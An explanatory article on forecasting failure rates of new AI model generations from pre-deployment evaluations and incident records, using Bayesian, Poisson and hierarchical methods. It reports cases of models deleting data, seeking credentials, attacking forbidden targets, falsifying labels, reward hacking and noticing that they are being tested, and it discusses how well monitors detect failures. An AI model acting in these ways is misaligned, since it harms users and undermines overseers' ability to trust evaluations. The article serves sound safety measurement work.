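# Combining Pre-Deployment Evaluations with Incident Records to Forecast Failures of New AI Model Generations

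## Forecasting a system that has no record of its own

Failure forecasting for a new AI model means estimating, before release, how often the model will fail once people use it. The model has no incident record to calculate that rate from, just as a new drug or operation has no record of how often it harms patients. But the developer usually knows how its earlier models failed in use and has test results for the new one.

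When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the model had no *incident record*, meaning failures that users, staff and monitoring systems had found in real use. Astra is a language model that can carry out long computing tasks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's earlier models did have an incident record, and the company published part of it two weeks later in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the preceding six months. For Astra, OpenAI had *pre-deployment evaluations*, which are any tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave that are run before its release. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own past work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of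 Astra's runs and 73 runs of its *predecessor*, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rates and exposure

A *failure rate* is the number of failures of one defined kind divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which such a failure could have occurred. Exposure might be conversations for a chatbot, miles for a car or flight hours for an aircraft. Astra had 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of 0.063%, and Sol had 73, a rate of 0.135%. The rate depends heavily on how a failure is defined. On the two milder grades of the same severity scale, the rates were 13.62% and 19.46%.

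A *generation* is a new model or design that may differ from the one before it in capability, training or architecture. A *release* is one version of a system's software that its maker puts into service, and one generation may go through many releases. Failure rates can change greatly within a generation. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological misuse, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra in the 18 days between its first access and its final report. The variants shared one trained model but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with some filters switched off, that rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, so a test of the first variant would have predicted the second's behavior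 poorly. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

### Why neither body of evidence is enough

The incident record comes from an earlier model, and training a new generation lowers some failure rates, raises others and leaves many about the same. In OpenAI's replay, Astra drew fewer flags than Sol for deception but more for searching for credentials. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations. The rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

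Pre-deployment tests examine the new system itself, but they are small and unlike real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI name narrow coverage as one cause, since a test suite may leave out the uses that would trigger a failure. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* makes the same point with the example of GPT-4, whose safety rules users bypassed with prompts shortly after release, despite extensive testing.

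Testers also pick hard cases on purpose, so their failure rates can't be used directly as forecasts. In a test that OpenAI built from the hardest hacking problems it could find, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target 55.4% of the time. That is about 400 times the rate of serious flags, of all kinds, that it received in the replay of ordinary coding work.

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, examined Astra before release and found that in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting, the model's written reasoning stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

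Even if the tests are realistic and the model doesn't know it is being tested, its failure rate may change after deployment, because the rate is an average over conditions and the mix of conditions may shift. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but fail in different combinations of fog and winding road. Suppose a car fails on 1% of foggy trips and 0.01% of clear ones. If a tenth of its test trips are foggy, its measured failure rate is 0.109%. The same car would have a failure rate of 0.307%, nearly three times as high, in a town where three trips in ten are foggy.

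### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the usual tool for combining a record with a test. It starts from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The *likelihood* of a rate is the probability of the observed test result if that rate were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each rate, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*, which is the probability of each rate given the test result.

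Suppose a developer's previous model failed in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The engineers have tried to fix the problem, and they think there is an 80% chance that the fix did nothing and a 20% chance that it cut the rate to 1 in 10,000. They then run 2,000 realistic test conversations and see no failures.

| Possible rate | Prior | Likelihood of no failure in 2,000 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
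|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.819 | 0.164 | 0.60 |

Each likelihood is the chance of a good conversation raised to the power 2,000 (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ and 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). The clean test halves the probability that the fix did nothing, from 80% to 40%, and the average forecast falls from 8.2 failures per 10,000 conversations to about 4.6. In practice the failure rate can take any value, so the prior is a curve over all possible rates, but the steps are the same. The incident record goes into the prior and the test results into the likelihood. People mostly disagree about how firmly the record should fix the prior, and whether a failure in a test counts the same as a failure in use.

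### What a clean test rules out

Tests for serious failures often find none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule for *n* above 30 and urges surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero.

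By this rule, one million test conversations without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. If users then hold one billion conversations with a widely used AI model, up to about 3,000 failures would still be consistent with the test result. The true number may well be far smaller, even zero, but the test alone cannot show that. To lower the upper limit to three failures, the developer would need a billion test conversations without a failure, as many as the real ones. Methods for extrapolating to rare events are meant to avoid this requirement.

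In Astra's replay, none of the 54,218 runs received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 runs, or about 55 per million.

That bound holds only for tasks like the ones in the test, and another of Apollo's results shows how much this can matter. Apollo gave Astra a data-labeling job in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. The rule of three puts the rate below 1.5 per 10,000. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate more than eleven times that bound. The bound didn't apply to these runs because the change in the prompt made them a different exposure.

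An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. With that bound as the rate, Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance that the child was ill. The three authors' own best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance. Using the upper bound therefore understated the chance of illness. A developer would make a related mistake by comparing the upper bound for its new model with the measured average for the old one, since almost any new model would look worse, however safe it was.

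### Two extreme policies

A forecaster could treat the new generation as the same system as its predecessor and carry the old failure rate over unchanged or, at the opposite extreme, treat it as wholly new and rely on its own tests. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this choice with a medical example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no reaction.

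Carrying over the old agent's rate gives an estimate of 0.15%. Ignoring the old agent gives a best guess of zero and, by the rule of three, an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. *Borrowing* is a compromise that lets data on the old agent inform the estimate without determining it. Winkler and colleagues do this with a beta distribution, a family of curves whose two parameters behave like counts of imaginary patients. Their prior has the old agent's rate as its mean and allows a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as risky. This prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 imaginary patients. Adding the real patients gives 0.042 reactions in 195, or 0.022%. For comparison, the table includes a prior with the same mean but more imaginary patients.

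| Use of the old agent's record | Estimate for the new agent | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | 0.15% | 0.15%, if the old rate is exact |
| Prior worth 1.5 reactions in 1,000 patients | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| Prior worth 0.042 reactions in 28 patients | 0.022% | 0.11% |
| Wholly new system | 0% | 1.8% |

The upper bound in the third row is oddly low. After only 167 patients, it is below the old agent's known risk, although a clean run of that length would have had a 78% chance even if the new agent were no safer. This happens because the prior puts about 80% of its probability on rates below 1 in 10,000. A doctor who agreed to the stated mean and the stated 5% might not have agreed to that. So an intermediate amount of borrowing does not guarantee a sensible answer, and a forecaster should check what a prior implies before using it.

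A forecast that doesn't borrow from other systems' records also rests on hidden assumptions. Statisticians who want a neutral prior have several to choose from, and Winkler and colleagues show that these give very different results when there are zero failures. For the 167 patients, the 95% bound on the reaction rate ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. All the usual neutral priors also put half their probability on a reaction rate above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

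The same-system policy, which assumes that failure rates do not change, has forecast AI models' failures fairly well. Williams and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, which regenerates replies in past conversations with the unreleased model. Their method came closer to GPT-5.4's real rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it came closer in 8. The same-system policy works well for failures whose rates have not changed, but the developer does not know before release which failures those are. Statistical methods for new generations therefore lie between treating the new model as the same system and ignoring its predecessors' records. Hierarchical models, for instance, set the weight given to earlier generations according to how much failure rates differed among them.

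### Known failures and new kinds

These calculations require a failure that someone has already defined. Williams and colleagues could forecast 20 rates because they had 20 written categories and an automated grader for each. A kind of failure that nobody has seen has no category and no rate from an earlier model, and ordinary test scores omit it because no one is counting it. One such failure appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI calls it "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (satisfying the measure used in training without doing the intended task). Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, but they already knew about the behavior when they ran that check.

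In another case, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI staff saw failures that existing evaluations had not captured while using a model built for long-running tasks in a limited internal trial. The company paused access, then built new evaluations from the failures. Forecasters could then estimate how often later models would fail in the same ways.

For kinds of failure that no one has seen yet, a forecast can only limit how common a new one could be without the auditors finding it, and that limit depends on their ability to recognize it. Williams and colleagues recorded a prediction of this kind, that no new misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. That threshold equals the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations in which no such behavior was found. A new kind of failure just below that rate could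 still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

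## Turning incident records into failure rates

A forecaster needs a failure rate to set a prior, but most incident records contain only counts. Turning a count into a rate requires a fixed definition of the failure, the exposure, the model version in use, and the chance that someone noticed and reported a given failure, which is usually the hardest of these to find.

### The Poisson model with under-reporting

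If every conversation has the same small chance of failure and failures don't influence one another, the number of failures follows a *Poisson distribution* with mean λ*E*, where λ is the failure rate and *E* is the exposure. Its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10.

Some failures never enter the record. Suppose each failure is recorded with probability *d*, the *detection probability*, independently of the others. If *n* failures occur, the number recorded follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over the possible values of *n* gives another Poisson distribution, with mean λ × *E* × *d*.

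The table applies this to 10 million conversations with each model.

| Model | Failure rate | Detection probability | Expected failures | Expected recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| New model that fails twice as often | 2 in 100,000 | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| New model with a better monitor | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 100 | 40 |

Both new models produce the same distribution of recorded failures, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from the failure count, however large it is. The record determines only the product of λ and *d*, so the forecaster has to learn *d* from another source.

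People could read a random sample of conversations and check how many of the failures they find had also set off the monitor, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would require an enormous sample. Capture–recapture takes less work and compares the failures found through two channels. Suppose a monitor flags 60 failures, users report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 failures that users reported, which suggests that it detects 30% of failures and that there were about 200 in all. This estimate assumes that the two channels detect failures independently. If the monitor tends to catch the same failures that users notice, the true total is higher.

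Automated monitors can miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Monitors therefore reported at most 61.7% of all incidents, and a smaller share if some incidents went unreported.

Uncertainty about *d* also limits how precisely the failure rate can be estimated, however many failures are recorded. Suppose a forecaster has 20 recorded failures and is 95% sure that *d* lies within a factor of 2 of the best guess. On the log scale, the variance is roughly 0.05 for the count and 0.125 for *d*. These add, so the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3. With 2,000 recorded failures, the factor would still be 2.0.

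Comparing models is easier, because *d* cancels from the ratio of their recorded rates if it was the same for both. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) relies on this assumption to compare one year with the next. If a developer upgrades its monitor along with its model, *d* no longer cancels, but the developer can partly correct for this by running the new monitor on stored conversations with the old model.

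The statistical model leaves out false alarms, which add to the count. One false alarm per million conversations would add 10 flags to the old AI model's 20 genuine ones. The statistical model also leaves out clustering, as when a faulty update affects many users in one afternoon. Clustering makes counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, so statisticians often switch to the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the spread.

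Counting news reports instead of incidents can affect how much the monthly counts vary. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that had generated 565 news reports. The variance of the monthly incident count was 1.2 times its mean, close to the ratio of 1 expected from a Poisson distribution. Elsewhere the paper gives ratios of 12 to 14, apparently for news reports counted by publication date.

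### Definitions and versions

Definitions of an AI incident differ. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, accepts alleged near misses. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, even if nobody has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

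That choice can change a count by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries for 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. Two described harm on a large scale, so the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts start from a question with a fixed form: how many events of a given kind occur in a given period among a given group with a given opportunity for harm? The analyst then has to define the exposure as well as the failure.

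For the chatbot question, the exposure was the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Scaling this up to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated failures from OpenAI's figures on undesired responses. By their reading, ChatGPT's default model gave such responses about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 arrived in August, and 8% after an update in October. The number of undesired responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the rate per relevant conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

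The absolute numbers are probably too high, since OpenAI measured its percentages on especially challenging conversations. The direction of the change is uncertain too. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of 2 in the failures and 1.5 in the exposure, they estimated only a 58.6% probability that exposure rose and the rate fell.

The 33% failure rate for 2025 is an average over three versions, none of which failed at that rate. A forecaster who used it for the next model would start too high, at about four times the latest version's 8%. Even a record labeled "GPT-5" would mix two releases of one generation, with failure rates of 20% and 8%.

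### Three sources of incident data

| Source | Exposure | Model version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own monitoring | Yes, from usage logs | Yes | Outsiders seldom see the data |
| Mandatory reports to authorities | Rarely | The EU template asks for it | Narrow scope, little publication |
| Public collections | No | Only if the source material names it | Counts depend on news coverage and editors |

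Developers are in the best position to calculate failure rates, because they can use their logs to link each failure to a model version and to count the conversations without failures. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring: fast filters that screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged messages, and periodic reviews of stored logs. But outsiders cannot analyze records that companies keep private, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Even published figures can be hard to use. For example, OpenAI gave some of its self-harm figures only as graphs or relative changes.

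Mandatory reporting covers few failures. The EU's AI Act provides for reports on serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of developers and mainly cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also lists China and South Korea.

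The European Commission's template includes a field for the software version, so an authority could link a failure to a release. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting frameworks, and the common elements they found did not include exposure, meaning how much a system is used. California's rules for driverless cars are an exception because companies must report miles driven as well as collisions.

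The design of a reporting system affects *d*. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries on seven dimensions, including who reports, whether the law requires it, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. They found that few systems both punish failures and help people learn from them, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report an incident voluntarily. In aviation, the regulator handed its voluntary system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. For AI, Wei and Heim suggest separate channels for the groups that learn of failures, and note that some developers still offer users no way to report harm. Such reforms would raise the number of recorded failures even if the models failed no more often than before.

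Public collections cover the widest range of harms but are the least useful for estimating rates. Human editors build the AIID from submissions, mostly of news articles. Its entries list the implicated system and the alleged deployer, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The system listed is often a product, such as ChatGPT, rather than the model behind it.

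The AIID's totals also depend on what its editors look for. The database gained 108 entries in the three months to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that a cluster of Kosovo cases in the later batch came from a deliberate search of local news, and warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger, automated monitor that uses language models to find incidents and hazards in the news. In November 2026 the OECD's site listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. One event can have several entries if articles about it appear more than four days apart. In the search for chatbot self-harm cases, the monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem,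 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a failure and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize the part AI played, record it and disclose it, and then the database's editors have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If each filter let through 70% of the cases that reached it, the database would contain 12% of all failures. If each let through 80%, the database would contain 26%, so the number of recorded incidents would more than double with no change in the failure rate.

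### Checking public counts against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues used California's collision reports to test how well the AIID tracks real events. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the AIID's monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents and the monthly number of reported collisions was only 0.123. Slow reporting didn't explain the weak correlation, since shifting one series by up to six months raised it to 0.199 at most.

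They also used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, while AIID incidents rose because the suspension made news.

Some of the mismatch arises because the two sources count different things. The AIID series included events outside California and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which would appear in the state's collision reports. So the comparison doesn't isolate *d*, but it shows that a rise in the public count is poor evidence of a rise in collisions.

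### Forecasts of total counts

Several groups have nevertheless tried to forecast the number of recorded incidents. A project that began at a forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson regression to the AIID's yearly totals. The model assumes that the total grows by one constant factor each year until around 2021 and by a different one after that, and it gives recent years more weight.

To test the model, the team predicted the number of incidents in each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. The predictions were 91, 120 and 204, and the recorded totals were 98, 149 and 215. The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for an extrapolation of recent growth, although the extrapolation was closer in two of the three years. The model's 90% ranges contained all three totals, but the team had tuned their width on those same years.

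The project's median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025 and 1,902 for 2030. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 for 2025, according to Globaia, a website with a timeline of AI incidents. The Index counts on a different basis and had 233 incidents for 2024 where the project had 215, so growth is the fairer comparison. The project forecast 40% growth from 2024 to 2025, and the Index recorded 55%. These totals may change because the database continues to add incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The project also adjusted its forecasts so that totals could not fall.

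Abraham and colleagues forecast autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID with ARIMA, a method that projects a series from its own past values and errors. They forecast 0.8 incidents in each of the next 12 months, which is essentially the long-run average, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. The negative counts are an artifact of the method.

In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), members of the forecasting site also predicted the OECD's count of healthcare AI incidents and hazards for February to May 2026. The OECD counted 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. Early forecasts put a 72.5% probability on a total between 105 and 134, so forecasters expected growth to slow from 75% to 30% or less.

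### Why a total doesn't forecast one model

The expected total is the sum of λ × *E* × *d* over all AI systems in use. If the total rises from 300 to 450 while use doubles and detection improves by a fifth, the average failure rate has fallen by 37.5%.

The OECD also divides incidents by the volume of AI news, but this doesn't solve the problem. According to its site, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor, describes their share of AI-related events as stable. Both denominators measure press coverage rather than how much AI is used.

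Many recorded incidents also depend on what people choose to do with AI. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's May–July roundup, 52 fell under scams or influence operations. Such incidents could become more common because more criminals adopt the tools, even if a given model complies with harmful requests no more often than before.

Even an accurate forecast of the average failure rate would be little help in predicting how often one new model fails. Suppose the new model accounts for 5% of all use and fails three times as often as the rest, and its failures are just as likely to be detected. It would raise the total number of recorded failures by only 10%, which is smaller than the hackathon model's error for 2023.

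## Estimating a new generation's failure rate from its predecessors

A developer can forecast a new generation's failure rate better from the rates of several of its own earlier generations than from an industry-wide total. The average of those rates suggests what to expect from the next generation, and their spread shows how far off that estimate could be.

Take an invented developer with three earlier generations, whose monitor detected the same share of failures throughout.

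| Generation | Failures | Conversations | Failures per million | Natural log of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 million | 20 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 million | 6 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 million | 3 | 1.10 |

Pooling the three generations gives 88 failures in 15 million conversations, or 5.9 per million, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 7.2. Two of the three generations had rates outside that interval. The interval measures uncertainty about the average failure rate across past conversations, so it would keep narrowing as old conversations accumulated, even if every generation's rate differed from the last. Jia, Hou and Papadimitriou (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Updating using Data*, describe the same mistake in structural engineering, where analysts who pool data sets from different conditions become overconfident.

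### The hierarchical model

A *hierarchical model* avoids this by giving each generation its own failure rate. It has two layers:

- The number of failures in a generation follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*E*, where λ is that generation's failure rate and *E* its exposure.
- The log of λ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which are the same for all generations.

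The model uses logs because failure rates can't be negative and tend to change proportionally. If τ is 0.5, 95% of generations have rates within a factor of 2.7 of the center, since *e* raised to the power 1.96 × 0.5 is about 2.7. If τ is 1, the factor is 7.1.

Since the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, the log of a rate based on *y* failures is roughly normal, with a variance of about 1/*y*. This approximation is poor when *y* is very small. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in medicine to combine the results of separate clinical studies.

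### Shrinkage

Suppose for now that μ and τ are known. Write *x* for the log of one generation's observed rate, σ² for its variance and θ for the log of the true rate. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for θ is proportional to

exp[−(*x* − θ)²/2σ²] × exp[−(θ − μ)²/2τ²].

The first factor is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Its peak lies where the derivative of the exponent is zero, which means that (*x* − θ)/σ² = (θ − μ)/τ². Solving for θ gives

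θ = (1 − *B*)*x* + *B*μ, where *B* = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

*Shrinkage* moves the estimate from the generation's own record toward the common mean by a fraction *B*. Suppose the invented developer launches a fourth generation and records 4 failures in the first 200,000 conversations, a rate of 20 per million. The earlier generations center on 7.1 per million, and σ² is about 1/4. If τ is 0.5, then *B* is one half and the estimate is 12 per million. The estimate would be 16 if τ were 1 and 7.4 if τ were 0.1.

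Shrinkage decreases as a generation's own record grows. *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (Bunea, Cooke and colleagues, 2003) shows this for a nuclear plant with no failures, using a related model and data from four other plants with high failure rates. The other plants' data raise the plant's estimated failure rate by 18% after 100 hours of operation and by about 5% after 1,000 hours, and they make almost no difference after 10,000 hours.

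### The forecast before any data

Before release there is no *x*, so the forecast for the new generation depends only on μ and τ. The forecast is uncertain because the new generation's log rate varies around μ with variance τ², and because the developer has to estimate μ, with variance *V*.

Each past generation's observed log rate varies around μ with variance σ² + τ², because it includes both count noise and a real difference between generations. Weighting the generations by the inverse of these variances gives

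*V* = 1/Σ[1/(σ² + τ²)],

where the sum runs over the past generations. With unlimited conversations, every σ² would fall to zero, and with *k* generations *V* would fall to τ²/*k*. The total variance of the forecast would then be τ²(1 + 1/*k*).

So the standard deviation of the forecast can't fall below τ. Logging more conversations removes only the count noise, and adding more generations reduces only the uncertainty about μ. In the example, count noise makes up about 4% of the variance between the observed log rates, so a hundred times as many conversations from the same three generations would hardly improve the forecast.

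The floor also limits how much information predecessors' records can provide. A count of *y* failures estimates a log rate with variance 1/*y*, so the records of all earlier generations together are no more informative than 1/τ² failures of the new generation would be. That is 100 failures if τ is 0.1, 4 if τ is 0.5 and 1 if τ is 1.

By contrast, *Efficient Reliability Demonstration using the Probability of Test Success and Bayes Theorem* (Grundler, Dazer and Bertsche, 2022) lists tests of predecessor products as one source of prior knowledge. Its basic formula adds earlier successes and failures to new ones with equal weight. Using that formula with a predecessor's tests is equivalent to setting τ to zero.

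### Exchangeability and drift

The model treats generations as *exchangeable*, which means shuffling their labels would not change the probabilities. Its forecast would be the same if the three rates had arrived in the order 3, 6, 20 instead of 20, 6, 3. Once μ and τ are known, the latest generation's rate gives no further information about the next generation's rate.

That assumption is reasonable for similar pumps at different power plants. It is harder to defend for AI models, because developers build each generation partly from the previous one, fix failures they have seen, and reuse data and training methods. Neighboring generations may therefore be more alike than distant ones, and failure rates may steadily rise or fall.

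The alternative is a *drift model*, in which each log rate equals the previous one plus a step. The steps have an average δ and a standard deviation ω, which has the same role as τ. If δ is zero, the best forecast is the latest rate, as in the same-system policy. Otherwise, the forecast continues the trend.

In the example, the exchangeable model's forecast centers on the geometric mean of the three rates, 7.1 per million. The drift model without a trend centers on 3 per million. In the version with a trend, the log failure rate changes by an average of half of ln(3/20), or −0.95, per generation. Each generation therefore has, on average, about 39% of the previous one's failure rate, which gives a forecast of 1.2 per million for the fourth generation. The highest forecast is about six times the lowest, although all three use the same data.

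We also cannot tell from the data which model is right. The failure rates fell twice in a row, but if the three generations were exchangeable, their rates would still fall twice in a row one time in six.

OpenAI's published rates allow a small test on real AI models. Williams and colleagues report how often nine kinds of disallowed content appeared in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecasting model's predictions missed when it was applied to the earlier generations' rates.

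| Forecast for | Exchangeable: geometric mean of earlier rates | Drift without trend: latest rate | Drift with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from two generations | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, from three generations | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The ranking reverses from one row to the next. Several rates jumped between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the trend model projected another jump that didn't happen. Hate content, for instance, had risen from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, so the trend model forecast 127 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 17.8. One generation later, the trend model was the most accurate. The nine categories probably share causes, such as a change in how OpenAI trained refusals, so each row is closer to one independent test than to nine.

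The latest rate was never the best or the worst forecast. A developer with a short history can sensibly use it as the default center of a forecast and allow for rises and falls around it. Two changes in the same direction are not enough to support projecting a trend. Better support would be, for example, a known reason for the improvement that will also apply to the next generation.

### Why τ needs an informative prior

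So far τ has been a given number, but the developer has to learn it too. The three log rates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.96. With so few values, the true τ could easily be several times larger, and the standard correction is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30, from a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom. The 95% range for the new log rate is then

1.96 ± 4.30 × 0.96 × √(1 + 1/3), or 1.96 ± 4.77.

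(The first 1.96 is the mean of the three logs and matches the usual multiplier only by coincidence.) On the original scale, the range is a factor of 118 each way, from 0.06 to about 840 failures per million. The trend model's range is even wider, a factor of about 280 each way, because it has only two steps from which to estimate both δ and ω.

A Bayesian forecaster puts a prior on τ. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that priors meant to be neutral work poorly when there are few groups. A flat prior, which treats all values of τ as equally likely, gives no usable answer with one or two groups. It gives a usable answer with three, but Gelman worries that even with four or five it leaves too much probability on large values of τ.

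The table compares several assumptions about τ for the invented developer. All use the exchangeable model, leave out count noise and center on 7.1 per million.

| Assumption about τ | 95% range, as a factor each way | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | about 450 million | about 0 to 3 billion |
| Estimated from the three generations with a *t* distribution | 118 | 0.06 to 840 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 16 | 0.5 to 110 |
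| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 7 | 1.0 to 48 |
| Known to be 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 to 22 |

The upper end of the first range is about 3,000 failures per conversation. Gelman advises treating an absurd result like this as a sign that the forecaster knows something the prior left out, and adding that knowledge to the prior.

A *half-normal* prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero, so it allows values near zero and makes very large ones improbable. Gelman's 2006 paper recommends the half-*t* family, which has a longer tail, when there are few groups. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favors the half-normal with scale 1.

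The scale matters a great deal with only three generations, so it should be based on evidence. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine a handful of studies. One solution, used in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022), is to look at how much results varied between studies in many past analyses. An AI developer may have only three or four generations but track dozens of failure types in each, so it could look at how much the rates of other failure types varied between generations.

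Williams and colleagues tracked rates in 20 categories for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Thirteen rates rose and seven fell, with a root-mean-square change in the log rate of 0.76, a factor of 2.1. In a drift model without a trend, this estimates ω. In the exchangeable model, the difference between two generations has variance 2τ², so τ is 0.76/√2, or 0.54. The nine categories with four generations of data give a τ of 0.67, or 0.44 without extremism, the rarest and most erratic category. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 or slightly more would fit these figures.

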